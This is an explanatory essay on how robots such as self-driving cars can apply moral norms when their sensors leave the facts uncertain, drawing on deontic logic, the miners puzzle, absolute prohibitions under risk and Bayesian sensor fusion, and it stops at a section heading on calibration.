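# Moral reasoning in robots that are unsure of the facts: combining probabilistic perception with norms

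## Factual uncertainty, moral uncertainty and norms

Machine ethics, a field shared by computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that take moral and legal rules into account when they act. Much of the work concerns robots such as self-driving cars and care assistants. Designers often give such a robot its rules as conditional commands: if a person is in the way, stop; if the patient has not consented, do not touch her. Each rule depends on a fact that the robot has to establish through cameras, radar and other sensors, which give evidence of varying strength rather than certainty. For a robot, moral reasoning under uncertainty is the problem of deciding from that evidence what it may do.

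*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives a small traffic example that illustrates most of the difficulties ("doxastic" means concerning belief, "deontic" concerning duty). An emergency vehicle is coming up behind an autonomous car. The car should move right to let it pass, but must not do so if a cyclist is riding there, and the car cannot determine whether one is.

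### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing what is right

The car faces factual uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how things are or how they will turn out. Nobody in the story disputes the rules, and a clear view of the right-hand side of the road would end the doubt. Sensor uncertainty is the part of factual uncertainty that comes from perception. Factual uncertainty also covers questions that a perfect camera would not answer, such as whether a cyclist in plain view is about to swerve.

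Moral uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains when all the facts are known. For example, people do not know how to weigh the interests of animals against those of humans (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, *Moral Uncertainty*, 2020). A self-driving car might predict with certainty that braking hard will save a dog and break its passenger's wrist, but still have no way to compare the dog's life with the wrist. Two people who agree on every fact of the case may still disagree about that comparison. According to the three philosophers, there is extensive research on decisions under factual uncertainty but little on decisions under moral uncertainty.

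As a rough test, uncertainty is factual if a perfect sensor and a perfect forecast would remove it, and moral otherwise. The distinction matters to engineers because a robot can often reduce factual uncertainty by driving closer or looking again, but it can't determine the value of a dog's life that way.

The test works less well when the question is who counts as someone to protect. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes an air-traffic system called ETHAN that ranks four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage self, do not damage property. Suppose a delivery robot with the same ranking finds a damaged humanoid robot lying across its path, twitching and calling for help. The ranking would treat the humanoid as property, the lowest priority. It is unclear whether that is correct, and a crab on the pavement raises a similar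 doubt. Some of the doubt looks factual (does it feel anything like pain?) and some looks moral (if it did, would that be enough to earn protection?). The two questions are hard to separate, because which facts are worth looking for depends on what one thinks earns protection.

A programmer can accidentally hide the difference between factual and moral uncertainty. If the software holds the line "someone to protect: 0.3", the number might mean a 30% chance that there is a human under the blanket, or 30% confidence that machines of this sort deserve protection at all. The robot should lift the blanket to resolve the first uncertainty, but doing so wouldn't resolve the second. So it helps to use "probability" for facts and "credence" for confidence in a moral view.

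### Norms and their notation

A norm is a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually on a factual condition. Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Its building blocks are atoms, basic statements that the logic treats as true or false. The traffic case needs only three:

- r: the car moves right
- e: an emergency vehicle is approaching
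- c: a cyclist is on the right

Deontic operators go in front of these. The customary letters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* record, are O, P and, less often, F:

- O r: moving right is obligatory
- F r: moving right is forbidden, which is the same as O ¬r (obligatory not to)
- P r: moving right is permitted, which is the same as ¬F r (not forbidden)

Most norms worth giving to a robot hold only under some condition. Straßer (2009), in *A Deontic Logic Framework Allowing for Factual Detachment*, makes the same observation about ethical norms in general. The notation puts the condition after a bar, so that O(r | e) reads "moving right is obligatory given that an emergency vehicle approaches". Detachment is the step from the conditional norm and the truth of its condition to an obligation that holds now:

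O(r | e) ∧ e → O r

Engesser and Ciabattoni explain why an ordinary "if e, then O r" cannot replace the notation with the bar. In classical logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. On a road with no emergency vehicle, "if an emergency vehicle approaches, driving into the river is obligatory" would be true, and so would every other norm with that condition. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore treat conditional norms as separate statements that the system's designer writes down. They also keep "and" and "or" out of what a norm commands, which blocks Ross's paradox, where the duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it.

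Norms also have exceptions. Legal norms in particular are often assumed to be defeasible, that is, open to defeat by special circumstances, as *Detachment in Normative Systems* notes. There are two simple ways to write an exception down. One builds it into the condition:

O(r | e ∧ ¬c)

The other leaves the general norm alone, adds a prohibition for the special case, and gives the prohibition more weight:

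O(r | e) with weight 1, F(r | c) with weight 2

The two versions are equivalent for somebody who knows whether the cyclist is there, but quite different for a car that does not. Under the first, the duty to move right does not detach until the car has established that the lane is free. Under the second, it detaches as soon as the siren is close, and the cyclist is only a possible reason against moving. Whoever writes the rule therefore chooses where the burden of proof lies, perhaps without noticing.

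The last notion is the contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because another duty has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday cases, such as "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". For a robot, let z stand for being in a closed zone and l for leaving it:

F z, and O(l | z)

Such duties have caused logicians a lot of trouble. The standard puzzle is Chisholm's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out in four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. The first two sentences seem to imply that Jones ought to tell them, and the last two that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction,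 although the story is an ordinary one.

Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid the problem by having the robot choose the option whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. Their logic allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden. A robot that strays into the closed zone breaks one norm, and if it stays there it breaks a second. Leaving is therefore better whatever positive weights the designer chose, at least while no other norm interferes. Uncertainty about the facts complicates this approach too, because a robot that is unsure of its position cannot tell whether it has broken the first norm, and so whether the second applies.

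### The car with numbers attached

With the weights above, and with the emergency vehicle certainly there, each action has a cost that depends on the cyclist alone.

| | Cyclist on the right | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 |

Failing to move right always violates the weight-1 obligation. Moving right violates the weight-2 prohibition if the cyclist exists and violates nothing otherwise. The choice would be clear if the car knew the facts, since it should hold its position if the cyclist exists and move right otherwise.

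The original example has no probabilities in it. To supply some, suppose that in situations like this one a cyclist is on the right 10% of the time. This is the prior, the probability before the sensor has reported anything. Suppose also that the car's detector finds 90% of the cyclists who are there, and that it raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nobody is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a cyclist after a detection:

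P(c | detection) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.090 / 0.135 ≈ 0.667

and after no detection:

P(c | no detection) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 0.0116

Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 have a cyclist and 900 do not. The detector gives an alarm for 90 of the 100 cyclists and, wrongly, for 45 of the 900 empty lanes, so 90 of its 135 alarms, or two in three, are correct. It gives no alarm in the other 865 situations, 10 of which do have a cyclist.

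The figure of 0.667 is lower than people tend to expect from a detector that finds nine cyclists in ten. Empty lanes are so much more common than occupied ones that even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. The probability therefore depends on how often cyclists are present as well as on the detector. On a road where only 1% of such situations involve a cyclist, the same alarm from the same detector would leave the probability at about 0.15.

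A robot's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given its sensor readings so far. Here, the belief state after a detection is 0.667 for a cyclist and 0.333 for no cyclist. If the car were also unsure about the emergency vehicle, it would need a probability for each of the four combinations of e and c, and each further atom would double that number. When a new reading arrives, the old belief state serves as the prior for the next update. All of this assumes that the error rates are right and that the resulting probabilities are calibrated, meaning that statements given probability 0.667 turn out true about two times in three.

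### Where the logic and the sensors do not fit

The norm F(r | c) forbids r only when c is true, but the detector gives only a probability of 0.667 that c is true. Detachment, the rule that derives the prohibition from the norm and c, does not define what follows from a probability.

The prohibition on moving right applies in full if the cyclist is there and not at all if the lane is empty. Calling the move "forbidden with probability 0.667" therefore makes sense as a description of the car's evidence, but not as a prohibition. It also doesn't settle what the car should do, which is the purpose of having norms.

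Leaving c undecided is worse. The car knows e, so O(r | e) detaches and moving right is obligatory. It does not know c, so F(r | c) detaches nothing. A program that acted only on the duties it could derive would find one duty, with no prohibition against it, and would steer into a space that holds a cyclist two times in three. The program would have made no logical error. In a system of this kind a missing fact has the same practical effect as a false one, and for a prohibition that protects somebody this is the dangerous direction. (Engesser and Ciabattoni do not leave their car in this position, since their full logic also allows rules about what the car believes.)

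Builders of ethical machines have often avoided the problem of uncertain facts by assuming that someone else has dealt with it. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, found that researchers throughout the literature assume the ethical reasoner will receive complex and sometimes subtle information about the situation, but seldom say so openly. Ronald Arkin's group, by contrast, stated that its "ethical governor", a module that vetoes unlawful uses of force by a targeting system, presupposes accurate recognition of targets, with measures of uncertainty attached.

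The assumption also limits what a proof of good behaviour can establish. To verify ETHAN, its developers replaced the emergency planner with a component that produced random plans, each labelled with the ethical concerns it would violate. They then showed that the system picks a plan only if every alternative is labelled with a more serious violation. This proof covers how the system chooses between labelled plans, but not whether the labels are accurate, so a plan labelled "harms nobody" could still harm someone.

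The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues shows how common this arrangement was up to 2020. They searched eight databases with no limit on publication date and included 49 papers describing 48 machines. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and probabilistic reasoning was among the least common. Only one design, a household robot called Utilibot that existed mainly as a thought experiment, relied on probabilistic reasoning alone. About 34% of the machines took data from real or simulated sensors. Only 27% processed their input automatically, so for roughly three out of four, a person had to do some of the preparation by hand. If a user types in that a patient has consented, for example, the machine does not have to estimate whether she did.

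Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, read the survey as finding that machine ethics rarely addressed the effect of uncertainty. This is a fair reading of the survey's counts, though the survey does not put it in those words. Exceptions include Han and colleagues, who brought uncertainty into a logic-based moral reasoner in 2012, and HERA, a software library for comparing ethical principles, which included it as an extra variable. The survey is also six years old, and since then Kolker's group has made uncertainty its main subject, as have Engesser and Ciabattoni.

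Kolker and colleagues borrow an explanation for why the gap lasted so long from the philosopher J. E. J. Altham. Moral philosophers may have believed that uncertain cases needed no principles of their own, because ethics would establish what is valuable and decision theory would provide the method for pursuing it when the facts are in doubt.

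## What a moral rule requires when the facts are uncertain

The division of labour that Altham described leaves out an earlier question: what does a rule such as "give the patient the drug that cures him" require of somebody who doesn't know which drug that is? The usual starting point is a case the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes.

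### Given the facts, and given the evidence

Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can choose between three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

Jill objectively ought to prescribe the cure, whether that is B or C, because it would be best for John and a fully informed doctor would choose it. This "ought" depends on all the facts. In another sense she ought to prescribe A. People would blame her for gambling on B even if B turned out to be the cure, and she can't follow the advice "prescribe the cure" without knowing which drug that is. Philosophers call this second "ought" subjective if it depends on her beliefs, and prospective if it depends on her evidence. The subjective and prospective "oughts"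 can differ when beliefs don't match the evidence, as in a robot whose detector outputs 0.99 when its track record supports only 0.7.

It is tempting to link the objective and subjective senses with a simple rule: do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Jackson's case refutes it. B has an even chance of being objectively right, and so does C. A has no chance at all, because one of the other two is certain to be better, and yet A is what Jill should prescribe. The rule fails because it ignores how much she stands to lose. The encyclopedia illustrates this with expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let a cure be worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, with B and C equally likely to be the cure:

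EU(B) = EU(C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

EU(A) = 90

Engesser and Ciabattoni draw the same distinction for their car. They find its objectively best action by checking the norms against the actual state of the road. To find the subjectively best action, they check the norms against every state that fits the car's beliefs and judge each action by its worst case. If the car has no belief either way about the cyclist, moving right risks a cost of 2, while staying has a cost of 1. Staying is therefore subjectively best, even if the lane is empty and moving right is objectively best.

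They take the worst case because averaging would require the unjustified assumption that the possible states are equally likely. A robot with a belief state doesn't need that assumption, since it has the probabilities. Worst-case reasoning would also be very cautious here. It would keep the car in its lane even after the detector reported nothing, although a cyclist is present in only about one in 86 such situations.

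### The miners

Jackson's case becomes a problem for logic when the rules are conditional. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case they trace through Derek Parfit to Donald Regan's 1980 work. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, the rescuers don't know which, and flood water is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but that would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

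| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | All saved | All drowned |
| Block B | All drowned | All saved |
| Block neither | One drowned | One drowned |

If either shaft is equally likely, blocking one at random saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. So it seems obvious that:

(1) The rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

But these also seem right:

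(2) If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.

(3) If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.

(4) The miners are in A or in B.

Now reason by cases. Suppose that the miners are in A. Then by (2) the rescuers ought to block A. Suppose that they are in B. Then by (3) the rescuers ought to block B. Either way:

(5) The rescuers ought to block A, or they ought to block B.

This contradicts (1). Each duty follows by detachment, known in ordinary logic as modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q.

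A robot can make this mistake without using any English sentences. Suppose a program lists the states of the world its sensors leave open, works out which duties hold in each, and acts on any duty common to all of them. In the mine, this seemingly cautious program would find the duty to "block exactly one shaft" in both states and would then have to pick a shaft at random.

The traffic case has the same structure once the car has a compromise available. Suppose the car can slow down and edge slightly to the right, leaving tight gaps for both a cyclist and the emergency vehicle, with a loss of 0.2 in either state. Suppose also that the designer has written the exception into the duty to yield, as O(r | e ∧ ¬c), so that holding position breaks no norm if a cyclist is there.

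| | Cyclist | No cyclist | Expected cost after an alarm (0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move fully right | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Hold position | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Slow down and edge over | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The car ought to hold position if there is a cyclist and move fully right if there isn't. Reasoning by cases therefore leaves only these two options. But edging over is the best action given the evidence, even though it is not the best action in either case.

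### What has to give

An objectivist rejects (1) and says that the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. G. E. Moore added that people may be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. This doesn't justify leaving both shafts open, because everybody is certain that doing so is not the best course given all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe a driver at a blind intersection. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the objectively best choice, but it is still not what the driver ought to do. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even though the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes would be the same. They credit Allan Gibbard with the explanation that a decision under uncertainty depends on how much better or worse one outcome is than another, as well as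 on how the outcomes rank.

This matters for any robot that decides by adding up broken norms. Suppose its only norms are (2) and (3), each with weight 1. Blocking neither shaft certainly breaks one norm, while blocking A breaks one with probability 0.5. A robot that minimised the expected weight of broken norms would therefore block a shaft and risk ten lives. Under Engesser and Ciabattoni's worst-case count, all three actions would tie at 1. Both methods need a further norm against drowning people, whose weight grows with the number drowned.

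Subjectivists keep (1) and reject (2) and (3). They accept only that the rescuers ought to block A if the rescuers *know* the miners are in A. Andrić defends this view in *The Case of the Miners* and offers a reading of the two conditionals that fits it. Kolodny and MacFarlane's main objection concerns advice. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." On the subjectivist view, she has made a false claim about what the rescuers' evidence supports, but she was obviously trying to correct them. Similarly, a remote operator who can see the cyclist and overrules the car is correcting its decision, not commenting on the quality of its sensor data.

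The natural reply after Jackson's case, that "ought" is subjective in (1) and objective in (2) and (3), removes the conflict but has two problems. It implies that the adviser isn't disagreeing with the rescuers, and it allows too few senses of "ought". Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about water. She can tell that leaving both shafts open would end with all the water in B, and that sandbags in A would eventually give way and let half the water into each shaft. Blocking A would therefore lose exactly one miner wherever they are, and she says that the rescuers ought to do it. That isn't the best choice given either all the facts or the rescuers' evidence, so she must be using a third sense. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts". It is less of a problem for software than for a theory of English, because a programmer can label each verdict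 with the body of information behind it (the car's, the operator's, or both together).

Other replies change the logical form of the rules. One reads (2) as "it ought to be that, if the miners are in A, the rescuers block A". This stops the derivation of (5), but Kolodny and MacFarlane show that, on standard assumptions, a slightly longer argument still leads to the equally bad conclusion "the rescuers ought to block one shaft". A primitive operator for conditional duty, like the O(r | e) of the traffic rules, stops both arguments. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that all known languages seem to build conditional duties from an ordinary "if" and an ordinary word for obligation, which would be an astonishing coincidence if the combination were an idiom. This is a fair point about English, but it matters less for a robot's rule language because the designer can define whatever operators she likes.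 She still has to say when O(r | e) yields O r, a step called detachment, and the puzzle returns there. Engesser and Ciabattoni make unrestricted detachment an axiom, so (5) follows in their logic. This is harmless because their (5) means only that one of the two duties is in force, and they choose the action in a separate calculation.

Kolodny and MacFarlane themselves give up modus ponens. In their account, an "ought" is true or false relative to an information state, the set of possible worlds that the known facts leave open. The clause "if the miners are in A" temporarily removes the worlds where they are in B, and "the rescuers ought to block A" is true relative to the worlds that remain, so (2) is true. But if the miners are in A and nobody knows it, the information state still includes worlds where they are in B. Then (2) and "the miners are in A" are both true, but "the rescuers ought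 to block A" is false.

They prove that modus ponens remains safe when the condition is already known, because supposing it then rules out no further possibilities. It is also safe, with a mild restriction on the condition, when the conclusion doesn't depend on anybody's information. For example, if the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B, and they are in one of the two, then we can correctly reason by cases that they have a jackhammer or a blowtorch.

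Few other philosophers seem to have accepted the proposal to solve the puzzle by rejecting modus ponens. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues for a solution that keeps modus ponens, and Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, calls rejecting it "orthogonal to the puzzle itself". In a later paper, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that a proper understanding of logical consequence avoids the challenge to modus ponens, but then presents a new counterexample to it. Boylan, in *Miners and modals*, finds the same puzzle in the "should" that expresses expectation and argues for a probabilistic solution. More recently, Caso (2026) proposed another account in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

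The dispute matters less to an engineer than it may appear. Kolodny and MacFarlane themselves prove that modus ponens never leads from known premises to a false conclusion. Someone who defines a valid argument as one with this property can keep modus ponens and give up reasoning by cases. On either view, a robot may conclude that it has a conditional duty when it knows the condition is true, but not when it merely supposes so.

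A sensor doesn't provide knowledge in this sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane model information as a set of known facts, without probabilities. They note that the model could use probabilities, and the simplest version keeps every world whose probability is above zero. A detector with any error rate would then never rule anything out, so the car could never detach a duty that depends on the cyclist. For the car to detach any such duty, someone has to decide what chance of error is small enough to ignore. Moral philosophers have debated that threshold mostly in connection with absolute prohibitions.

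### Absolute prohibitions under risk

An absolute prohibition holds no matter how much good would come of breaking it. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that nobody may ever punish someone they know to be innocent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a prohibition implies when an act has only some probability of being forbidden, and finds problems with each available answer.

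If any probability above zero were enough to forbid an act, almost every act would be wrong, since almost any act might, say, break a promise one has forgotten. No court could convict anybody, because there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent. A robot under such a ban on endangering people would have no permitted option. Moving would be forbidden because the probability of a cyclist is still 0.0116 after a clear reading, and further clear readings would lower it but never to zero. Staying put would be forbidden too, because delaying an emergency vehicle might also lead to a death.

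If the rule instead forbids the act only when the robot is certain of the relevant facts, it never forbids the act, because a detector that never gives a probability of 0 never gives a probability of 1 either.

The remaining option is a threshold, which forbids the act, whatever its benefits, if p is above some limit t. Philosophers object that any particular limit, such as 0.1% rather than 0.2%, looks arbitrary. An engineer would set the limit by comparing how bad the two kinds of error are, but an absolutist can hardly accept that, since an absolute prohibition is supposed to hold regardless of the consequences.

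Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a harder problem for thresholds. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a sniper shoots him first. Under the sniper's moral theory, she must shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but is absolutely forbidden to shoot one who doesn't realise what he is doing. She can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

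Let the limit be 0.05, and let each skier have an independent probability of 0.04 of being innocent. Each shot is below the limit, so she may take it, and perhaps must. The probability that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 1 − 0.9216 = 0.0784

which is above the limit. She may shoot the one and she may shoot the other, but she may not shoot both. She could reply that she judges each shot on its own and never the pair. But suppose that she can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a risk of 0.0784 and is forbidden, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets makes the difference.

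Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do one thing whether or not you do another, and appropriate to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like a bomb that is defused if you cut either the red wire or the blue wire but explodes if you cut both. The skiers don't interact in this way.

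### Counting by person, by intention or by total

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to each person separately. Neither skier faces a risk above 0.05 of being innocent and killed, so the sniper may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This resolves the original case and also permits criminal courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people but expose any particular one to only a small risk.

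A per-person limit on risk doesn't handle two risks to the same person. If the limit is 0.05, a car may pass the same cyclist twice at a risk of 0.04 each time, although the total risk is 0.0784. Huemer's other objection is more serious. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in any of three ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, bomb a building with 500 people in it who have a 10% chance of all being non-combatants, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The per-person limit forbids only shooting the one man. Similarly, a delivery robot with a limit of 0.05 could not take a route past one pedestrian at a risk of 0.06, but it could take a route past thirty pedestrians at an independent risk of 0.04 each, where the chance of hitting at least one is about 71%.

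Other absolutists restrict the prohibition to intended harm. They rely on the doctrine of double effect, under which causing harm that one merely foresees can be permissible even when intending the same harm would be forbidden. A bomber pilot may be unsure whether civilians will die but sure that he doesn't intend it. Huemer answers that people can intend to harm somebody without knowing whether that person is innocent, as the sniper does. Absolutists must then still say how probable the person's innocence has to be before the act is forbidden. The doctrine doesn't help with the car, because hitting a cyclist is never the car's goal, so every collision would be a side effect and the prohibition would never apply.

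One could also put the limit on the total risk of a whole series of acts. The sniper may then shoot either skier, but having shot one she may not shoot the other. This is perhaps tolerable for two shots. For long series it isn't, and long series are what machines produce. If a robot takes an independent risk of 0.001 a thousand times, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

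A sniper on a mountain might face her choice once in her life, but a car makes the same kind of choice every day. The same program also runs in many cars, so a thousand cars that each take the risk once also reach a total risk of 0.63. If the total were limited to 0.05, one car could make only 51 manoeuvres. To make a thousand, it would have to keep the risk of each below about 0.00005.

Huemer makes the same point about courts. Even if they convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, millions of trials will push the total risk of convicting innocent people far above it. He then asks whose verdicts should count towards the total. If each juror counts only her own, a juror who has already convicted one doubtful defendant needs stronger proof to convict the next. If she counts everybody's, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. Adding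 up risk this way would have equally odd results for cars, since an old car would have to refuse a gap that a new one beside it could take, or a car in one city would have to stop because of manoeuvres in another.

The figure of 0.63 assumes that errors are independent, but errors from a shared program often are not. If they have a common cause, such as a detector that misses cyclists in dark clothing, violations come in clusters. The chance of at least one violation is then lower, but when violations do occur, there are more of them. The expected number is 1 in either case (1,000 × 0.001), which is a reason to think the probability of at least one violation is the wrong thing to limit.

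### Deontology with expected values

Deontological theories, which judge acts by rules and rights as well as by results, can also use the expected-utility formula. The most literal way is to give each outcome two numbers, one for violations and one for everything else, and compare the second only when the first are equal. This amounts to zero tolerance again, because any reduction in the probability of a violation, however tiny, outweighs any benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee-Stronach (2018) avoids this by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. But if a robot ignores a 0.001 risk of a violation on a thousand independent occasions, the probability of at least one violation is 0.63.

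Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020) use a single scale that caps the value of ordinary benefits. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. The prohibition on killing an innocent person is therefore absolute when the facts are known, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. This ingenious approach is probably the best one available to an absolutist.

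The skier case still poses some difficulty for this view. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50 on this scale and saving twenty is worth 70, since the value has to level off below 100. A shot with a 0.04 chance of killing an innocent skier has an expected disvalue of 40. One shot is worth 50 − 40 = 10, so the sniper should take it. Two shots are worth 70 − 80 = −10, so she shouldn't take both. This doesn't strictly violate Huemer's principle, because the second shot is no longer appropriate "whether or not" she takes the first. But it implies that saving the second ten people matters less because she has already saved the first ten, which few people believe.

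Seth Lazar defends a deontological decision theory of this general type, but thinks the standard formula needs further changes. For instance, it doesn't account for the fact that morality often permits people to do less than the best. Other philosophers, including Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum, doubt the whole approach. The formula gives an outcome the same value however likely it was. On their view, someone who recklessly endangers another person has wronged her even if she comes to no harm, so the outcome is not the same as if the act had been safe all along. Repetition remains a problem for newer proposals. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a rule called "filtered maximization" and a refinement called "cumulative filtration".

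### Putting a price on every violation

Huemer's own recommendation is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a certain violation counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a probability p of that violation counts against it with weight p × W. For the car, with weights of 2 for endangering the cyclist and 1 for failing to yield:

after an alarm, moving right costs 0.667 × 2 ≈ 1.33, which is more than 1, so stay

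after no alarm, moving right costs 0.0116 × 2 ≈ 0.02, which is less than 1, so move

Small risks no longer produce a paradox, because their expected costs add up. Two risks of 0.04 have an expected cost of 0.08 × W, and a thousand risks of 0.001 have an expected cost of 1 × W. The first figure is 0.08 rather than 0.0784 because a double violation counts twice. If the benefits also add up, a series of individually worthwhile acts is worthwhile as a whole. It doesn't matter who performs the acts or how many bullets they take.

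The method needs a numerical weight, W. The original example set W to 2, but any value above 1 would have given the same result. When probabilities are included, the car's action depends on how large W is. When there is no alarm, the car moves right if W is 80 (0.0116 × 80 ≈ 0.93) and stays put if W is 100 (0.0116 × 100 ≈ 1.16). The traffic rules don't determine which weight is correct. They imply at most that endangering a cyclist is worse than holding up an ambulance, and Gibbard found that kind of bare ranking insufficient.

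Decision theory doesn't supply the number either. Its representation theorems show that if a person's judgements about risky options satisfy certain conditions, some scale of utilities fits them. The judgements have to come first, and a designer who already knew the level of risk at which the car should stop moving right would not need the scale. Feldman also argues that expected utility doesn't solve the problem that often leads philosophers to adopt it, which is that nobody can act on the rule "do what will in fact be best".

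*Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* (Welch, 2017) proposes using comparisons instead of exact numbers, judging only which states are more plausible and which outcomes are better. After an alarm, these comparisons are enough to settle what the car should do. A cyclist is more plausible than an empty lane, and hitting one is worse than failing to yield, so both comparisons favour staying. After no alarm, the worse outcome is the less plausible one, so the comparisons favour different actions, and the car again needs estimates of how much worse and how much less plausible that outcome is.

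## How sensors yield probabilities, and when those are wrong

Weighing a cyclist's safety against an ambulance's delay requires a probability that the cyclist is there. In a working vehicle, a chain of programs produces that probability, and each program adds its own assumptions.

### From raw data to an atom

A camera delivers a grid of brightness values many times a second. Radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) deliver distances, and radar also measures speeds. A detector, usually a neural network that engineers have trained on labelled images, turns each camera frame into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "cyclist" and a score. The network computes a number z for every label and typically converts these numbers with the softmax function:

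score(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that boxes with a cyclist score of 0.8 contain a cyclist 80% of the time.

The simplest way to use a score is to choose a cut-off and count everything above it as a detection, as the detector in the traffic example does. A lower cut-off would find more than 90% of the cyclists but would also raise false alarms in more than 5% of empty lanes. Bayes' rule then has a convenient form in terms of odds:

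new odds = old odds × P(reading | cyclist) / P(reading | no cyclist)

A detection multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and no detection multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105. The resulting probabilities are 0.667 and 0.0116, as before.

A tracker connects one frame to the next. It first predicts how the scene has changed since the last reading and then updates the prediction with the new reading. Suppose that within a second a cyclist on the right leaves with probability 0.09, and one arrives in an empty lane with probability 0.01. A second after an alarm, before any new reading, the probability of a cyclist is

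0.667 × 0.91 + 0.333 × 0.01 ≈ 0.61

and a second after a clear reading it has risen from 0.0116 to about 0.020. Without new readings, both figures drift back to the prior of 0.1. A real tracker also estimates positions and speeds, and has to work out which box in the new frame belongs to which object in the old one.

Fusion combines readings from different sensors. Suppose the car also has a radar that registers 80% of cyclists and gives a false echo in 10% of empty lanes. If the two sensors err independently, their factors multiply. An echo contributes a factor of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, and no echo contributes 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22. After a camera detection, the probability of a cyclist is therefore 0.94 with an echo and 0.31 without one.

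The last step is to calculate the probability of an atom from the tracked object. The atom c refers to a place, "on the right", which somebody has to define in metres. If the tracker gives a probability of 0.8 that a cyclist is somewhere nearby, and three quarters of the probability in its position estimate falls inside the defined area, the probability of c is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The traffic example skips this step because its detector reports on c directly.

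### Noise and ignorance

Some of the uncertainty in these numbers is noise, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. At night, for example, a dark jacket and a dark hedge can produce the same pixels, and more training on such images will not separate them. The rest is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

The hit rate of 0.90 involves both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who has seen the detector find nine out of ten cyclists would estimate the same rate as one who has seen it find 900 out of 1,000. But a detector with a true hit rate of only 0.7 would find at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time, and would practically never find 900 out of 1,000. Further tests would make the first engineer's estimate more reliable, but a detector with a true hit rate of 0.90 would still miss about one cyclist in ten.

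The boundary between noise and ignorance depends on the equipment, since a thermal camera could distinguish the jacket from the hedge. A belief state doesn't record the difference, so a probability of 0.5 may describe a lane that a well-tested sensor has examined or one about which the car has no useful information. A better sensor or another look can reduce noise, but reducing ignorance requires more training and test data, which a car can't collect while an ambulance is waiting behind it.

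### Calibration and its measure

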